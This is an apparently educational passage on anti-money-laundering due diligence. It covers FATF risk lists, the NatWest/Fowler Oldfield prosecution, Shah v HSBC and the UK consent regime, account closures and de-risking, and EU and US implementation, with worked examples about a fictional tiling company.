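Countermeasures go beyond extra checks and can include prohibitions, which apply even if a customer provides better documents. A government may limit transactions with the country, stop that country's banks from opening branches, or make domestic banks close the accounts they hold for banks there. The United States, for example, prohibits such accounts for Iranian and North Korean banks.

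The bank can still accept business involving Myanmar. FATF's main concern is fraud and cyber-scams run from the country, and it does not want the extra checks to disrupt aid, legitimate charities or money that migrants send home. If a nurse sends £100 a month to her mother in Yangon, her bank might ask about the payments once and then let them continue. It should examine much more closely a new company in Myanmar that receives money from 30 unrelated people in a week.

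A grey-listed country has agreed to fix weaknesses in its system. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) does not call for enhanced due diligence for these countries. A bank should take those weaknesses into account, but a Vietnamese furniture maker with clear ownership and ordinary invoices may need only standard checks.

UK law has gone further. According to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), published in February, UK firms had to apply enhanced checks to customers established in a country on either list. Individuals count as established in a country if they live there; being born there is not enough. Under that rule, enhanced checks would have stopped being automatic for a pensioner in Monaco on 30 October, when FATF took Monaco off the grey list, even though her own circumstances had not changed.

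## Ongoing due diligence: NatWest and Fowler Oldfield

The Monaco pensioner's level of checks changed because FATF changed a list. More often, a customer's level of checks should change because the customer does something new, which the bank will notice only if it keeps monitoring the account after opening it. Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in Bradford, told NatWest in 2011 to expect sales of about £15 million a year. Over the next five years it deposited about £264 million in cash. In December 2021 NatWest became the first bank convicted under the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2007, and the court fined it £264.8 million.

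### What the bank has to keep doing

The bank uses Ana's estimate of Calder's monthly receipts as an expected-activity profile and checks later transactions against it. A good profile covers the form and direction of payments as well as the total. If Calder received its expected €167,000 a month in banknotes instead of bank transfers, the total would match but the business would look very different.

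The duty to examine large transactions with no apparent economic or lawful purpose also covers unusual patterns, even if each payment looks ordinary. If 40 strangers each sent Calder €3,000, any one payment might be for a bathroom floor. But if Calder then forwarded the whole €120,000 abroad the same afternoon, the bank should ask why.

The bank must also keep its customer records up to date, especially for higher-risk customers. If Calder opened a shop and started taking card payments, a bank that still used the old profile would question legitimate sales every month.

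### Scheduled and event-driven reviews

A scheduled review takes place on a fixed date, whether or not anything has happened. NatWest's policy required one at least once a year for high-risk customers. An event-driven review follows a change, such as a new director, a new line of trade or a request for information from the police.

Banks need both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events. If Calder's receipts grew by 5% every month, no single month would stand out, but after a year they would be about 80% higher, and a scheduled review should reveal the increase. If Carla sold her stake to a stranger a week after the yearly review, a bank that relied only on scheduled reviews would not look at the new owner for almost a year.

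Either kind of review can raise or lower the customer's level of checks, but lowering it should be harder. A bank that wrongly raises the level wastes some staff time and annoys a customer, but one that wrongly lowers it stops looking for the evidence that would reveal the mistake. NatWest partly followed this principle, in that a relationship manager, the employee responsible for a customer's dealings with the bank, could raise a risk rating alone but could not lower one.

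### Declared and actual activity

NatWest at first refused Fowler Oldfield because of its industry. According to the *Agreed Statement of Facts* between the FCA and NatWest, the relationship manager then resubmitted the application with more information. He explained that the company bought gold with cash from a currency dealer and sold it the same day to large purchasers, who paid by bank transfer. NatWest opened the account in November 2011 with a high risk rating, on condition that he stayed in close contact with the company and carried out an extra review after six months.

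He also wrote, "We will not handle any cash for this business." The FCA's *NatWest fined £264.8 million for anti-money laundering failures* describes this as an understanding that NatWest would not handle the company's cash, but according to the agreed statement, it is unclear whether he meant deposits, withdrawals or both. The difference matters because a gold dealer that buys scrap gold from the public needs to withdraw cash, while one that deposits cash must be selling gold for it or getting it from somewhere else.

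| Period | What the bank's records led it to expect | What went through the account |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to 6 November 2013 | Sales of about £15 million a year, paid by transfer; no cash handled by the bank | Over £36 million in by transfer, over £25 million out in cash, about £170,000 in as cash |
| November 2013 to June 2014 | Turnover of £30 million a year; cash mainly for buying gold; no figure for cash deposits | £9.8 million in as cash |
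| July 2014 to 23 June 2016 | The same until March 2016, then turnover of about £100 million, around 90% of it in cash | About £191 million in as cash |
| After 23 June 2016 | NatWest was by now helping a police investigation | £66.5 million in, nearly all as cash |

Until November 2013, money moved through Fowler Oldfield's account as expected for a business that bought gold for cash. Then the direction reversed, and the company deposited cash and transferred money to suppliers of precious metals. At the peak, it deposited up to £1.8 million in cash a day. At that rate, just over eight days' deposits would have equalled the annual sales it had forecast in 2011.

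### When NatWest should have looked again

There is no record that the relationship manager carried out the six-month review. NatWest never carried out a yearly review, the first of which was due in November 2012. It carried out only two full event-driven reviews in almost five years.

The first took place on 7 November 2013, just as the large cash deposits were starting, because the company had appointed two new directors, the later of whom had joined 16 months earlier. The analyst had a form that the relationship manager had completed in October. It listed a turnover twice the original forecast and £18 million of cash transactions in a year, although the bank was not supposed to handle this customer's cash. It also listed the UK as the only country to which the company made payments, although the company had sent money to Hong Kong, Belgium, Ireland and Italy. Cockerill (2021) notes in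 her sentencing remarks in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc* that the analyst apparently did not compare the form with the transactions.

A month later, Fowler Oldfield's risk rating dropped from high to low while NatWest was re-rating its business customers in bulk, without anyone examining the company. An earlier clean-up of industry codes had changed the company's recorded trade from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". The bank could never say for certain how the rating had changed, but the wrong code probably contributed. The lower rating may also have kept the company out of a separate project to repair the files of high-risk customers.

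By the end of December 2013, a new assessment of Fowler Oldfield was overdue. The company had deposited £395,500 in cash that month, more than twice as much as in the 22 months to early November. This called for a new assessment even though the sum was small for a company with a turnover of £30 million and jewellers often use cash. NatWest could have asked which jewellers were paying in cash and checked a few invoices without accusing the company of anything. Fowler Oldfield deposited more than £200 million in cash after that month.

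The bank already had the information it needed in the 2011 file, the October form, the account statements, and its own policy, which named "cash for gold" businesses as an example of high risk. It also had a report from its Pontefract branch, where a man had paid about £5,000 in £50 notes into the company's account in November 2012. When staff questioned him, he said that money laundering only concerned transactions above £10,000.

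The relationship manager raised the rating to medium in April 2014 and to high in March 2016. The second full review, also in March 2016, followed an application for a letter of credit and was unrelated to the cash. In it, he estimated turnover at about £100 million, around 90% of it in cash, and answered "No" to a question about whether the cash was disproportionate. The profile now matched the account better because he had rewritten it to fit. A bank should keep the old estimate next to the new one and ask for evidence of the change before it accepts the new figures, so that updating the record doesn't hide the discrepancy it should expose.

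### What the staff noticed

Staff who handled the banknotes gave some of the clearest warnings. In April 2014 staff at the cash centre in Washington, in north-east England, reported large deposits in round thousands and an unusual number of Scottish notes, which they had to count by hand because their machines could not. Some of the money smelled musty, which Cockerill treats as a sign of long storage rather than business use. In July 2014 the National Crime Agency told the bank that the money might be connected to the drug trade.

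In July 2015 a manager at the Basingstoke cash centre, days from retirement, called Fowler Oldfield's deposits the most suspicious activity he had seen in his career. The company had made 38 deposits, all in round amounts, at one branch on one day. The colleague he contacted asked the relationship manager about the deposits and was satisfied with the answer. That September, the company deposited £700,000 in one day at the Walsall branch. Cash sometimes arrived there in bin liners that split under the weight, and it filled both of the branch's floor-to-ceiling safes.

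Other staff did not report anything. The Southall branch took in £42 million without filing an internal report, and several branches complained mainly about storage and counting. To relieve the branches, the bank agreed in early 2016 to give Fowler Oldfield a 30% discount if it sent more of its cash by courier directly to the cash centres. However, the bank's monitoring system wrongly treated cash delivered this way as cheques.

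Once NatWest had credited the cash, the next bank saw only a transfer. A company that banked with Barclays received £46.8 million from Fowler Oldfield between July 2015 and August 2016, according to the FCA (2025). Barclays could have asked what the payments were for, but it could not notice the Scottish notes or the smell of the cash.

### Why nobody compared the two

Between November 2012 and June 2016, employees filed 11 internal reports about the account, and the automated system raised 10 alerts before the relationship ended. The investigators who handled these warnings could see the transactions, but until February 2015 they had no direct access to the company's risk rating or the forms describing its business. The analysts who reviewed the forms could have checked them against the transactions but apparently did not. The investigations were no better after February 2015, so access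 alone did not solve the problem.

The investigators relied heavily on the relationship manager. In April 2014 he told one of them that business activity had "pretty much been consistent throughout", although monthly cash deposits had risen from £148,760 to almost £1.9 million in five months. Another investigator accepted the same unverified explanation when she closed the Washington staff's report, and then suggested closing the automated alert because she had dealt with the report.

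About two weeks later, an investigator reviewing the next alert objected that nearly half of the turnover was cash. A more senior colleague closed the alert because there had been "no change in activity from previous investigation". The account did look much as it had a few weeks earlier, but the useful comparison was with 2011, or at least with October 2013. A customer's recent behaviour is a poor standard when that behaviour is the problem, because every month of unexplained cash makes the next month look more normal. The bank's main automated rule had a similar weakness because it flagged departures from past activity, and Cockerill says that dismissing alerts made future ones less likely.

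The relationship manager may not have been dishonest. NatWest dismissed him in 2018, partly for giving Fowler Oldfield confidential information about its credit monitoring, but found no evidence that he knew of any crime. He had visited the company often, and by 2014 it was the bank's most lucrative client in the Bradford region. Like the bankers in the Barclays deal, he knew the customer best but was badly placed to judge it alone.

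The UK tax authority, which supervised Fowler Oldfield's own money laundering checks, also missed the problem. It visited in December 2015, noted a "huge throughput of cash" and rated the company as willing to comply. But the inspectors probably did not know what the company had told NatWest in 2011, so they, unlike the bank, could not compare that with its actual cash activity.

### Faulty data and too many alerts

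Since about 2008, NatWest's system had recorded cash sent directly to cash centres as cheques, which carry less risk and had a higher alert threshold. The fault affected over £165 million of Fowler Oldfield's deposits. An analyst noted the discrepancy in October 2014 and again a year later, but apparently nobody passed it on. After finding a fix that cost about £8,500, the bank took several months to agree on funding and put it in place.

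From June 2014 to September 2015, the automated checks on the company's main account also included no rule specific to cash deposits. Until spring 2016, the system had no special rules for high-risk customers, so even a correct risk rating would have made little difference to these checks.

In late 2015 NatWest was receiving about 9,000 alerts a month, but only 70 people could use the system at once, and they could work through about 6,500. Suppose that 1% of the alerts, or 90 a month, pointed to real laundering. If staff picked alerts at random, they would never open about 25 of those 90. The larger danger is careless review of the alerts they do open, which is hard to spot from the results because someone who closed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Many investigators at the office that handled most of the Fowler Oldfield warnings were new, and they were under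 pressure to close cases within 30 days.

In January 2016 NatWest reduced its alert workload by switching off 16 rules that had led to few or no reports to the authorities. This method depends on sound investigations, because a useful rule looks useless if investigators wrongly dismiss its alerts. One of the 16 rules covered large cheque deposits and had flagged Fowler Oldfield three times, probably because the system mistook the company's cash for cheques. Between the switch-off and September, the company paid in over £131 million in cash through the affected channel.

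Linking alerts to each customer's profile would help with both problems. A general rule against large cash deposits flags every busy supermarket, and staff learn to ignore it. A rule that flags £50,000 of cash in a month only where the bank expects none would not flag the supermarket, but would have flagged Fowler Oldfield in November 2013. The bank would need a figure for expected cash deposits, which the October form lacked. Someone would also need to challenge that figure, because a launderer who knows the rule can forecast more cash.

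### The fine

Cockerill started from the £287.8 million that Fowler Oldfield had deposited between November 2012 and 23 June 2016. She took off 40%, mainly because NatWest's offence was poor monitoring rather than money laundering itself. She then doubled the result for a medium level of blame and added 15% so that managers and shareholders would feel the penalty. This came to £397.2 million, which she reduced by a third for the early guilty plea.

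The prosecution did not have to prove how much of the money was criminal. Eleven people had pleaded guilty to laundering offences, but those offences concerned cash delivered to the company over about three weeks in August and September 2016. The judge found no criminal intent at NatWest, although she said the money could not have been effectively laundered without the bank's failures.

NatWest had earned about £498,000 in fees, so the fine was roughly 530 times its revenue from the customer. Barclays had paid about 1.4 times its revenue from the £1.88 billion deal. If every bank faced a penalty on NatWest's scale, even a 0.2% chance of being caught would make the expected penalty larger than the fees. But this was the FCA's first criminal prosecution for money laundering failings, and it still uses civil fines for similar failings. Mishcon de Reya's *FCA imposes £44 million penalty on Nationwide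 for anti-money laundering failures* (2026) describes one such fine, for flawed systems for maintaining customer due diligence and monitoring transactions at the building society between 2016 and 2021. The regulator did not penalise any individual at NatWest. According to NatWest Group's *NWB Plc fined for breaches of regulations* (2021), the FCA had confirmed that it would not act against current or former employees unless new evidence emerged.

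## Refusing, leaving and reporting a customer: Shah v HSBC

NatWest accepted Fowler Oldfield's cash for years without getting good answers about where it came from. A bank can also make the opposite mistake and hold up clean money. In September 2006 HSBC's private bank in London delayed a $28.8 million transfer by Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, because it suspected that the money was criminal. In court, HSBC did not dispute that its suspicion was wrong. Shah and his wife sued the bank for more than $300 million and lost.

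### When the bank cannot finish its checks

Under Recommendation 10, a bank that cannot complete the due diligence measures must not open the account or carry out the transaction. It must end any existing relationship with the customer and consider sending a suspicious transaction report, though it does not have to send one.

Calder's bank opened the company's account under restrictions while it waited for Carla Weiss's passport. If the passport never arrives, the bank has to close the account. Whether it should also report Calder depends on why the passport is missing. Carla may simply dislike sending her documents to a bank she has never used. But if Ana says first that Carla is travelling and then that Carla has sold her shares, and asks the bank to forward the builders' payments to an account in a third country, the bank may well suspect a crime.

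Recommendation 20 requires a bank to report promptly once it suspects that money comes from crime or is meant for terrorism. The duty covers attempted transactions of any size, so a bank that turns a customer away may still have to report them. FATF does not require the bank to close the account of everyone it reports. The police may prefer the account to stay open so they can see where the money goes.

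The bank must not tip off the customer, which means revealing the report to him. Ordinary checks can do this by accident. If a bank has asked a customer nothing for six years and then asks where one payment came from, he can guess why. FATF's Interpretive Note therefore lets a bank stop its checks if it reasonably believes they would tip off the customer, but the bank should then file a report. The Central Bank of Bahrain, for example, has copied this rule almost word for word for the banks it supervises.

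| Situation | Checks | Account or transaction | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank cannot complete its checks | It has tried and failed | Refuse it or end the relationship | Consider one |
| The bank suspects a crime | Normally continue | National law decides whether the bank must hold the payment | Required |
| The bank suspects a crime, and its questions would tip off the customer | May stop | National law decides whether the bank must hold the payment | Required |

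### Four delayed payments

Shah had banked with HSBC since 2002. In July 2006 he moved about $28 million there from Crédit Agricole in Geneva, explaining that someone was trying to get at his Swiss account and that he would soon want to move the money back. When he asked HSBC to return it in September, the bank said only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations". It had reported him to the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), which then received such reports, and asked for consent to make the transfer. Supperstone (2012), in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd*, the High Court judgment that decided the case, sets out four such delays:

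| Shah's instruction | Amount | HSBC's report | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2006 | $28,807,432.88 | 21 September | 2 October | 3 October |
| 26 September 2006 | $7,282.50 | 28 September | None; Shah cancelled on 29 September | None |
| 6 February 2007 | $8,904,910.65 | 7 February | 14 February | 15 February |
| 28 February 2007 | £457,956.66 | 28 February | 2 March | 5 March |

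HSBC had no separate reason to suspect the last two payments. It reported them only because it had reported the first two, so a single suspicion was still delaying Shah's payments more than five months later.

According to Shah, the smallest payment did the most damage, the $7,282.50 he owed to a former employee, Mr Kabra. When the money did not come, Kabra told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was under suspicion of money laundering. The police searched Shah's home and office on 5 October. The Reserve Bank of Zimbabwe then asked him to explain the British investigation, which he could not do because HSBC would not tell him anything. In December the Reserve Bank made him move his investments into government securities, and in April 2007 it seized them, valuing them at about $307.5 million.

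The Reserve Bank returned the investments in June 2007 but kept the interest. Most of Shah's claim was for interest he said he would have earned on the open market, at 450% to 550% a year in Zimbabwe dollars. At the exchange rate the Reserve Bank had used, that interest came to about $331 million, more than the investments.

### The UK consent procedure

In the UK, a bank can commit a money laundering offence by moving criminal money even if it only suspects the money is criminal. It avoids the offence if it reports its suspicion and obtains consent before making the payment. The National Crime Agency, which replaced SOCA in 2013, now handles requests for consent.

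The authorities have seven working days to refuse, counted from the first working day after the report. If they don't reply in that time, the bank can treat this as consent. If they refuse, they have a further 31 calendar days, starting with the day of the refusal, to apply to a court to freeze the money. Suppose a bank asks on Monday 7 September 2026 for consent to pay £40,000 to a customer's supplier. If the authorities haven't refused by the end of 16 September, the bank can pay. If they refuse on that day, the bank has to hold the money until 16 October. Since 2017 a court has been able to extend the second period by up to 31 days at a time, to a maximum extension of 186 days. In this example, the full extension would hold the payment until 20 April 2027.

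The authorities consented to Shah's $28.8 million transfer on the last of the seven working days. Even a delay of that length can ruin a trader, and the customer cannot get a court to shorten it. *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (Longmore, 2010), the Court of Appeal's judgment on whether the case should go to trial, describes an earlier customer who had agreed to buy mobile phones for £235,000, including £35,000 of VAT, and export them for £215,000. He would have made £15,000 after reclaiming the tax. His bank suspected him and would not pay, and the court refused to order the payment because the bank would have broken the law by making it.

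The authorities can consent to a transfer without having cleared the customer. The Metropolitan Police began to investigate Shah soon after HSBC's first report and continued until at least mid-March 2007, although the authorities had by then consented to three transfers. An officer testified that he could let one payment through and still investigate others. He was also concerned that a long delay would alert the people involved.

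### What HSBC had to prove

The High Court dismissed Shah's claim without a trial, relying on a statement from HSBC's solicitor that unnamed employees had been suspicious. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2010. HSBC had not carried out Shah's instructions, which is ordinarily a breach of contract, and its only defence was that it suspected him. Longmore therefore held that HSBC had to prove the suspicion with evidence that Shah's lawyers could challenge. Otherwise, any bank could refuse to pay and avoid a trial by having its solicitor sign a statement.

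HSBC did not have to prove that its suspicion was reasonable. In this area of law, a person suspects something if he thinks there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. Vague unease is not enough, but a suspicion can rest on weak grounds. In a second appeal in 2011, the court also let HSBC withhold the names of the staff who had first raised the matter (Clifford Chance, *Suspicious minds*, 2011).

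The evidence therefore came mainly from Michael Wigley, the officer who decided which internal reports to send to SOCA. His office received about 10,000 a year from across the HSBC group and passed on about 4,500. He gave seven reasons for suspecting Shah:

- Colleagues who dealt with the account were suspicious.
- The money had left Crédit Agricole and was going back within months, which looked like layering.
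- Shah's explanation for this seemed implausible.
- It was the largest sum for which Wigley had ever requested consent.
- HSBC had reported activity on the account before.
- Nobody had told Wigley where the money was before Crédit Agricole.
- Shah lived in Zimbabwe, which Wigley believed was on the bank's list of high-risk countries.

Several of these reasons weakened under questioning. The account manager had checked Shah's explanation with Crédit Agricole, and Wigley admitted that if he had known this, the movement of the money would not have looked like layering. Wigley's report to SOCA also left out some of the reasons he gave in court. Supperstone still found him honest and accepted that he had genuinely suspected the money, which was all HSBC needed to show.

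NatWest's investigators trusted Fowler Oldfield's relationship manager too much, though he offered only his own assurance. Shah's account manager had checked his story with another bank, but Wigley never heard what she had found out. A reporting officer should ask the person who knows the customer for evidence and give much less weight to that person's opinion. The law gives the officer little reason to ask, because an honest but badly founded report has almost no consequences for the bank, while failing to report can mean up to five years in prison.

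### Why Shah lost

The contract had no written term allowing HSBC to delay a payment it suspected, but Supperstone held that such a term was implied, because a bank that suspects its customer has no lawful choice except to ask for consent. HSBC had therefore not broken the contract. Supperstone rejected Shah's argument that a bank should lose this protection if it has been careless. A bank could in principle still be negligent if it delayed making the report, but HSBC had reported each payment within two days of the instruction.

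Shah also argued that HSBC should have told him which authority it had reported him to, when and why. Supperstone disagreed, because a bank seldom knows whether its report has led to an investigation, and even an innocent customer could pass the information to someone the police were watching. SOCA was also reluctant to tell customers whether they were under investigation, because if it told everyone who was not, the others could infer that they were. It made an exception in June 2007 and told Shah's solicitors that it had not investigated him. Supperstone called this misleading, because the Metropolitan Police had investigated Shah.

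The claim would have failed even without these findings. The Zimbabwean search warrant did not mention HSBC or money laundering, and the Reserve Bank had told SOCA that it had been monitoring Shah for some time. Supperstone concluded that the Reserve Bank's own earlier concerns were the main cause of the seizure. He also thought that HSBC could not have foreseen the seizure, and that Shah could probably have paid Kabra from other money. HSBC lost its argument that its standard terms excluded liability for losses caused by governments, because it had offered no evidence that those terms were reasonable.

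Shah's barrister asked who should bear the loss when a bank wrongly stops an innocent customer's payment. Supperstone did not find the question helpful, but under his judgment the customer bears the loss if the bank honestly suspected them and reported promptly.

### Protection for banks that report

FATF's Recommendation 21 requires countries to protect banks and their staff from liability for disclosing a customer's information in a good-faith report, even if no crime took place. In 2015, the UK added an express protection from civil claims over good-faith reports. Its wording refers to the report, so if a customer sues over a delayed payment, the bank may still need to rely on the implied term from Shah's case.

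US law protects a bank from liability for reporting a possible crime and for not telling the customer. Courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith to get this protection. A federal appeals court in Atlanta held in 1997 that it must, and one in New York held in 1999 that the statute contains no such condition.

US banks also have no consent procedure. They generally have 30 days to file a report, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect, and can normally make the payment in the meantime unless they know the money is criminal. An American bank in HSBC's position could have sent Shah's $28.8 million on the day he asked and reported it afterwards. That is much better for an innocent customer, but criminal money would have reached Switzerland before any investigator read the report.

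### Accounts closed without reasons

On 10 November 2006 HSBC told Shah that it would close his accounts on 26 December, and it later extended the date to 28 February. Six days before the notice, he had emailed a complaint about the head of the bank's Africa department. He suggested in court that this complaint was the real reason for the closure. If a bank won't explain why it is closing an account, the customer can't tell whether the reason is a suspicion, a grudge or a lack of profit, and has little to challenge.

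Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) sets out the main changes to UK rules on account closures, which apply only to open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. The bank must give 90 days' notice instead of two months' and explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. It must also mention any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The changes followed a review of account closures that the FCA published in September 2023 (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

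The regulations contain exceptions, and a bank still cannot explain a closure in a way that would tip off the customer. But if banks now explain most closures, a customer who receives a vague letter may infer that the bank has reported him. Such a letter revealed nothing when banks rarely gave reasons. For much the same reason, SOCA normally refused to say who was not under investigation.

### Whole groups of customers

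A bank may also decide that a whole type of customer costs too much to check. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which carried a large share of the money that Somalis abroad sent home. Somalia had hardly any banks, so families there had few other ways to receive money. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order under competition law, and the two companies settled the following year.

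FATF calls this practice de-risking and says that banks should manage risk case by case instead of avoiding whole classes of customer. But its standard requires a bank to end a relationship only when the bank cannot complete its checks on a particular customer, and nothing in it obliges a bank to keep an unprofitable customer. If the checks on a small money-transfer firm cost £30,000 a year and its account brings in £8,000, the bank can close the account without forming any view about the owner's honesty.

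The United States has recently acted against account closures based on politics, religion or a lawful line of business. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It gave the federal banking regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk from their guidance and examination manuals, and 120 days to look for banks with policies that encouraged such closures. The regulators can respond with fines or other penalties. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported in preliminary findings that the nine largest had restricted services to lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, or required extra approvals for customers in them. These industries included oil and gas, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

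The order leaves the duties to check and report customers in place. It stops banks from closing accounts because of bad publicity, which is weak evidence of laundering. It would help a firm like Dahabshiil less, because a bank can still give the cost of its checks as the reason for closure. If the bank says that it suspects a crime, secrecy rules make the claim very hard for outsiders to test.

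## How the tiers became law in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom

British law required HSBC to hold up Jayesh Shah's money, but an American bank could have sent it at once and reported the transfer later. National law also decides how the levels of due diligence work, because FATF's texts do not bind banks. The EU and the UK have written simplified and enhanced due diligence into law under those names, while the United States has spread comparable duties over several rules.

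### How a non-binding standard gains force

A bank checks its customers because national law requires it and the authorities can punish it for failing to do so. TD Bank processed more than $400 million linked to a laundering network without promptly reporting the suspicious activity. It paid about $3.1 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). US authorities imposed those penalties under US statutes, and FATF later cited the case in its evaluation of the country.

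The evaluations put pressure on governments. Assessors give each country two sets of grades, as Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains. For technical compliance, they rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of the 40 Recommendations, based on whether it has the laws, institutions and powers that the Recommendation calls for. For effectiveness, they rate the country high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 goals, called Immediate Outcomes.

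A country can lose business because of a bad grade, although the grade carries no fine. The FACT Coalition, an American campaign group, points out in its *FACT Sheets* that major banks adjust their risk practices to FATF's findings. A government may therefore pass a law to protect its banks' foreign business, even if it sees little value in the law. FATF rated Canada non-compliant on five Recommendations in 2016 and on none in the evaluation published in September 2026.

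Many countries have changed their laws in this way. According to FATF's own count, reported by the digital currency trade site CoinGeek, 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. FATF partly credits its evaluations for the increase. It is judging its own programme, but it is at least easy to check whether a country has passed a law.

### The European Union: from fixed categories to one regulation

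The EU's 2005 directive listed types of customer that it treated as lower risk, including regulated banks, publicly traded companies and domestic public authorities. Unless it suspected a crime, a firm could generally skip the ordinary checks on these customers and collect only enough information to confirm that they were of a listed type. The rule was easy to apply, but it ignored differences in risk between customers of the same type, so a publicly traded mining company that won most of its contracts from one foreign ministry qualified as readily as a publicly traded supermarket chain.

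The 2015 directive replaced the automatic exemption with a risk assessment. Listed companies became an example of potentially lower-risk customers, and a firm had to establish that a particular relationship was lower risk before reducing its checks on the customer. It also had to keep monitoring the customer. The directive also extended mandatory enhanced checks to domestic PEPs. The 2018 directive tightened the limits on prepaid cards and specified the enhanced checks firms must make on customers from high-risk countries.

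A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each state then writes its own laws. Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from 10 July 2027, will bind firms directly.

| | 2005 directive | 2015 directive | 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified due diligence | Fixed categories of customer and product, largely exempt from the checks | Reduced checks after an assessment shows lower risk | The same, with time limits on some reductions |
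| Main automatic triggers for enhanced due diligence | Customers not physically present; banks outside the EU; PEPs living in another country | PEPs, foreign and domestic; high-risk countries; banks outside the EU | The same, plus applicants for residence in return for investment and some very wealthy customers |
| How it reaches firms | Through national law | Through national law | Directly |

The regulation also names the "standard" tier, which FATF's text does not. It calls for technical standards that cover "standard, simplified and enhanced due diligence", as Arendt's *Regulation on prevention of use of financial system for ML/TF purposes (AMLR)* shows.

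Firms will need to carry out checks on smaller one-off transactions than FATF requires:

| Occasional transaction | Threshold | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | €10,000 | All the ordinary checks |
| Cash | €3,000 | At least identify the customer and verify the identity |
| Transfer of funds by a bank or other financial institution | €1,000 | All the ordinary checks |
| Crypto-assets | €1,000 | All the ordinary checks; below €1,000, at least identify the customer and verify the identity |
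| Gambling stakes or winnings | €2,000 | All the ordinary checks |

Ana Ruiz changed €6,000 on Monday, €5,500 on Wednesday and €4,500 on Friday of one week, all in cash for Calder Tiles. Under FATF's threshold, the exchange office did not have to act until Friday. Under the regulation, it would have to verify whom it was dealing with on Monday and complete the ordinary checks on Wednesday, when the total reached €11,500. The cash rule also makes linked exchanges easier to spot, because the office has a name from the first day. However, someone who changed €2,900 at a time could still start without giving a name.

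The regulation gives firms less freedom to simplify than FATF does. In FATF's examples, a firm can delay verification until an account's transactions pass a set amount, but an EU firm will be able to delay it by at most 60 days for a lower-risk customer. It will also have to update its information on every customer at least once every five years, and at least once a year where enhanced due diligence applies.

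The regulation adds a wealth-management rule for very rich customers. It applies when a firm has rated the relationship higher risk, when it handles at least €5 million for the customer through personalised services, and when the customer's total wealth is at least €50 million, excluding their main home. The firm must then take further measures, including additional checks on the source of funds and controls on staff conflicts of interest. Marta Kolar, who claimed €10 million, would fall outside this rule. Barclays' clients in the £1.88 billion deal, which involved a clear conflict of interest, would probably have fallen within it.

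IDnow's *AMLA rewrites AML rules* predicts that the single text will stop firms from choosing the most lenient member state. This prediction, from a company that sells identity-checking software, is probably too confident, because national supervisors will still oversee nearly all firms and can interpret the same sentence differently.

The technical standards should narrow those differences. On 1 October 2026, the EU authority AMLA announced that it had finalised three sets, which National Law Review (2026) summarises:

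- The first distinguishes business relationships from occasional transactions and sets out when a firm must add transactions together. These are the criteria that banks and payment firms contested when AMLA published its draft in February.
- The second specifies what information firms must collect and verify, how they can check a customer remotely, which measures suit lower-risk customers and how firms must look for PEPs.
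- The third covers groups of companies, including branches in countries with weaker rules.

Mondaq (2026) adds that the second set gives firms a transitional period for existing customers.

The standards are still drafts. AMLA has submitted them to the European Commission, which had not yet adopted them according to Dillon Eustace (2026), an Irish law firm. They will apply six months after they enter into force, so they would have to enter into force by 10 January 2027 to apply when the regulation does. That looks unlikely, because the European Parliament and the Council have time to object after the Commission adopts them. Firms may therefore have to follow the regulation for some months without the binding detail in the standards.

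### The United States: several rules instead of three levels

American law has no general categories of simplified, standard or enhanced due diligence. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 mainly to make banks keep records and report large cash transactions. After the attacks of September 2001, it added rules on identification and foreign accounts. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which is the national financial intelligence unit and also writes the detailed rules, added a due diligence rule in 2016 that took effect in 2018. Each addition addressed a particular gap, and nobody reorganized the rules into tiers.

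| Rule | Main customers covered | What the bank must do | Nearest FATF level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Anyone who opens an account | Obtain a name, address, identification number and, for a person, date of birth, and verify the identity | Standard |
| 2016 due diligence rule | Companies for the ownership checks; all customers for the rest | Identify owners, build a risk profile, monitor transactions and update information | Standard |
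| Foreign private banking | Non-US clients whose accounts require at least $1 million | Establish the source of funds and the purpose of the account; examine senior foreign officials more closely | Enhanced |
| Foreign correspondent accounts | Foreign banks that hold an account at a US bank | Assess the foreign bank and its home country; make further checks on certain banks | Enhanced |

The nearest equivalent of simplified due diligence is a list of exceptions to the ownership checks, which covers listed companies, regulated banks and others. In this it resembles the EU's 2005 directive. If no special rule covers a customer, the bank decides how far to go based on its own risk profile. It may well ask a cash-heavy restaurant for more documents than a dentist, but it does so under its own programme, which government examiners inspect.

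The American ownership check has two parts, unlike FATF's three-step test. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how the bank identifies everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. If Calder opened an account in Chicago, the bank would record Ana and Carla Weiss as owners, and Ana again as the person in charge. FATF's test has the bank name a senior manager only if it finds no owner. Because the American rule always requires one, the form can look complete even though it leaves out Ben Okafor, who controls the company through the terms of his loan.

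An American bank can also generally rely on the company's own statement about who its owners are, unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on that statement. The bank has to verify that Carla Weiss is a real person with that date of birth, but not that she owns the shares. FATF expects the bank to take reasonable measures to verify both.

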